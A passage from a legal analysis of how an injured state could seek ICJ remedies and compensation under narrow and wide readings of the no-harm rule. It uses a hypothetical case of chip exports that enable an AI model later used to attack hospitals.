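Before judgment, the ICJ can order provisional measures to protect the rights in dispute. If T had delivered 40,000 of the 100,000 chips, V could ask the court to order T to withhold the other 60,000. V would need to show urgency and a plausible basis for jurisdiction. Such orders are binding, but they do not always work. In 1993 the ICJ twice ordered Belgrade to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. Belgrade did not comply, and the court later declared the breach but refused Bosnia even symbolic compensation for it.

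A final judgment could require T to end a continuing breach, which might mean repealing the rule that caused it, such as an exemption from checks for all buyers in B. T would also have to keep performing the duty. Judges are more reluctant to order guarantees of non-repetition. The ILC describes these as rather exceptional, and the ICJ refused them in the Bosnian case.

For a purely procedural breach, V would probably get only a declaration, as Argentina did from the International Court of Justice (2010) in *Pulp Mills*. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the separation of procedural and substantive duties artificial and complain that it ruled out any other remedy. Their criticism has merit, because a state assesses a project to find out how to avoid harm. But joining the two duties would not by itself entitle V to compensation,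 since V would still have to prove that a proper assessment would have led T to refuse the sale or change its terms, and that this would have stopped the attack.

If V proved causation, the compensation owed could be enormous. The ILC's special rapporteur on compensation, Mārtiņš Paparinskis, has proposed a safeguard against awards that would cripple the paying state, and Oyarzábal supports including one. After a trillion-dollar disaster, a state the size of T would invoke it.

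### The four states under each reading

The narrow reading of the no-harm rule covers only physical consequences and places the duty on the state where the dangerous activity happens. The wide reading also protects V's rights against digital attacks and extends the duty to exporting states. Much of the scenario depends on which reading a court adopts.

| State | Narrow reading | Wide reading | Facts that decide breach | Facts that decide compensation |
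|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (hosts the training) | Probably no duty, since the attack is not a physical consequence of the training | Owes a duty | What B knew about the firm; whether it regulated and inspected the data centre; whether it acted on warnings | Whether supervision would have stopped the attack or the theft of the model |
| T (exports the chips) | No duty | May owe a duty to assess the sale, and to refuse it if the danger is clear | Whether T required a licence and checked the firm; what its intelligence service knew before each delivery | Whether the firm could have found other chips in time; whether a warning would have protected the hospitals |
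| N (exports the tools) | No duty | May owe a lighter duty to review the manufacturer and T's export controls | What N knew when it licensed the machine and later servicing; whether it ignored repeated misuse | Whether N could have changed the manufacturer's sales to B, and whether this kind of attack was foreseeable |
| V (suffers the attack) | Probably no claim under the rule | Can claim as the injured state | Whether V had sent N or T a documented warning | Whether V can trace the attack to the model; whether it neglected its own security |

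On the narrow reading, V would probably lose against all three governments. It could still ask B to investigate and prosecute the attacker, but it would need another legal basis to claim that B must do so.

On the wide reading, the result depends on the evidence. Suppose T's officials approved the order without checking the firm, a routine check would have found nothing suspicious, and a stranger later stole the model. T would have breached its duty to assess the sale, and V would get a declaration. B might have to pay compensation if it had ignored reports of the firm's poor security and if an inspection would have led the firm to fix the weakness the thief used. N, which licensed its machine years earlier to a manufacturer with a good record, probably did nothing wrong.

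Suppose instead that T's intelligence service learned in February that people at the firm were planning to attack hospitals in V, and T allowed the chips to be exported in March and told nobody. T breached its duty to prevent the attack. It might still argue that the firm would have found other chips by November, but it could hardly argue that V would have left its hospitals unprotected despite nine months' warning. V would then have a strong claim to compensation for the damage that a warning would have prevented, provided it could find a court with jurisdiction over T.
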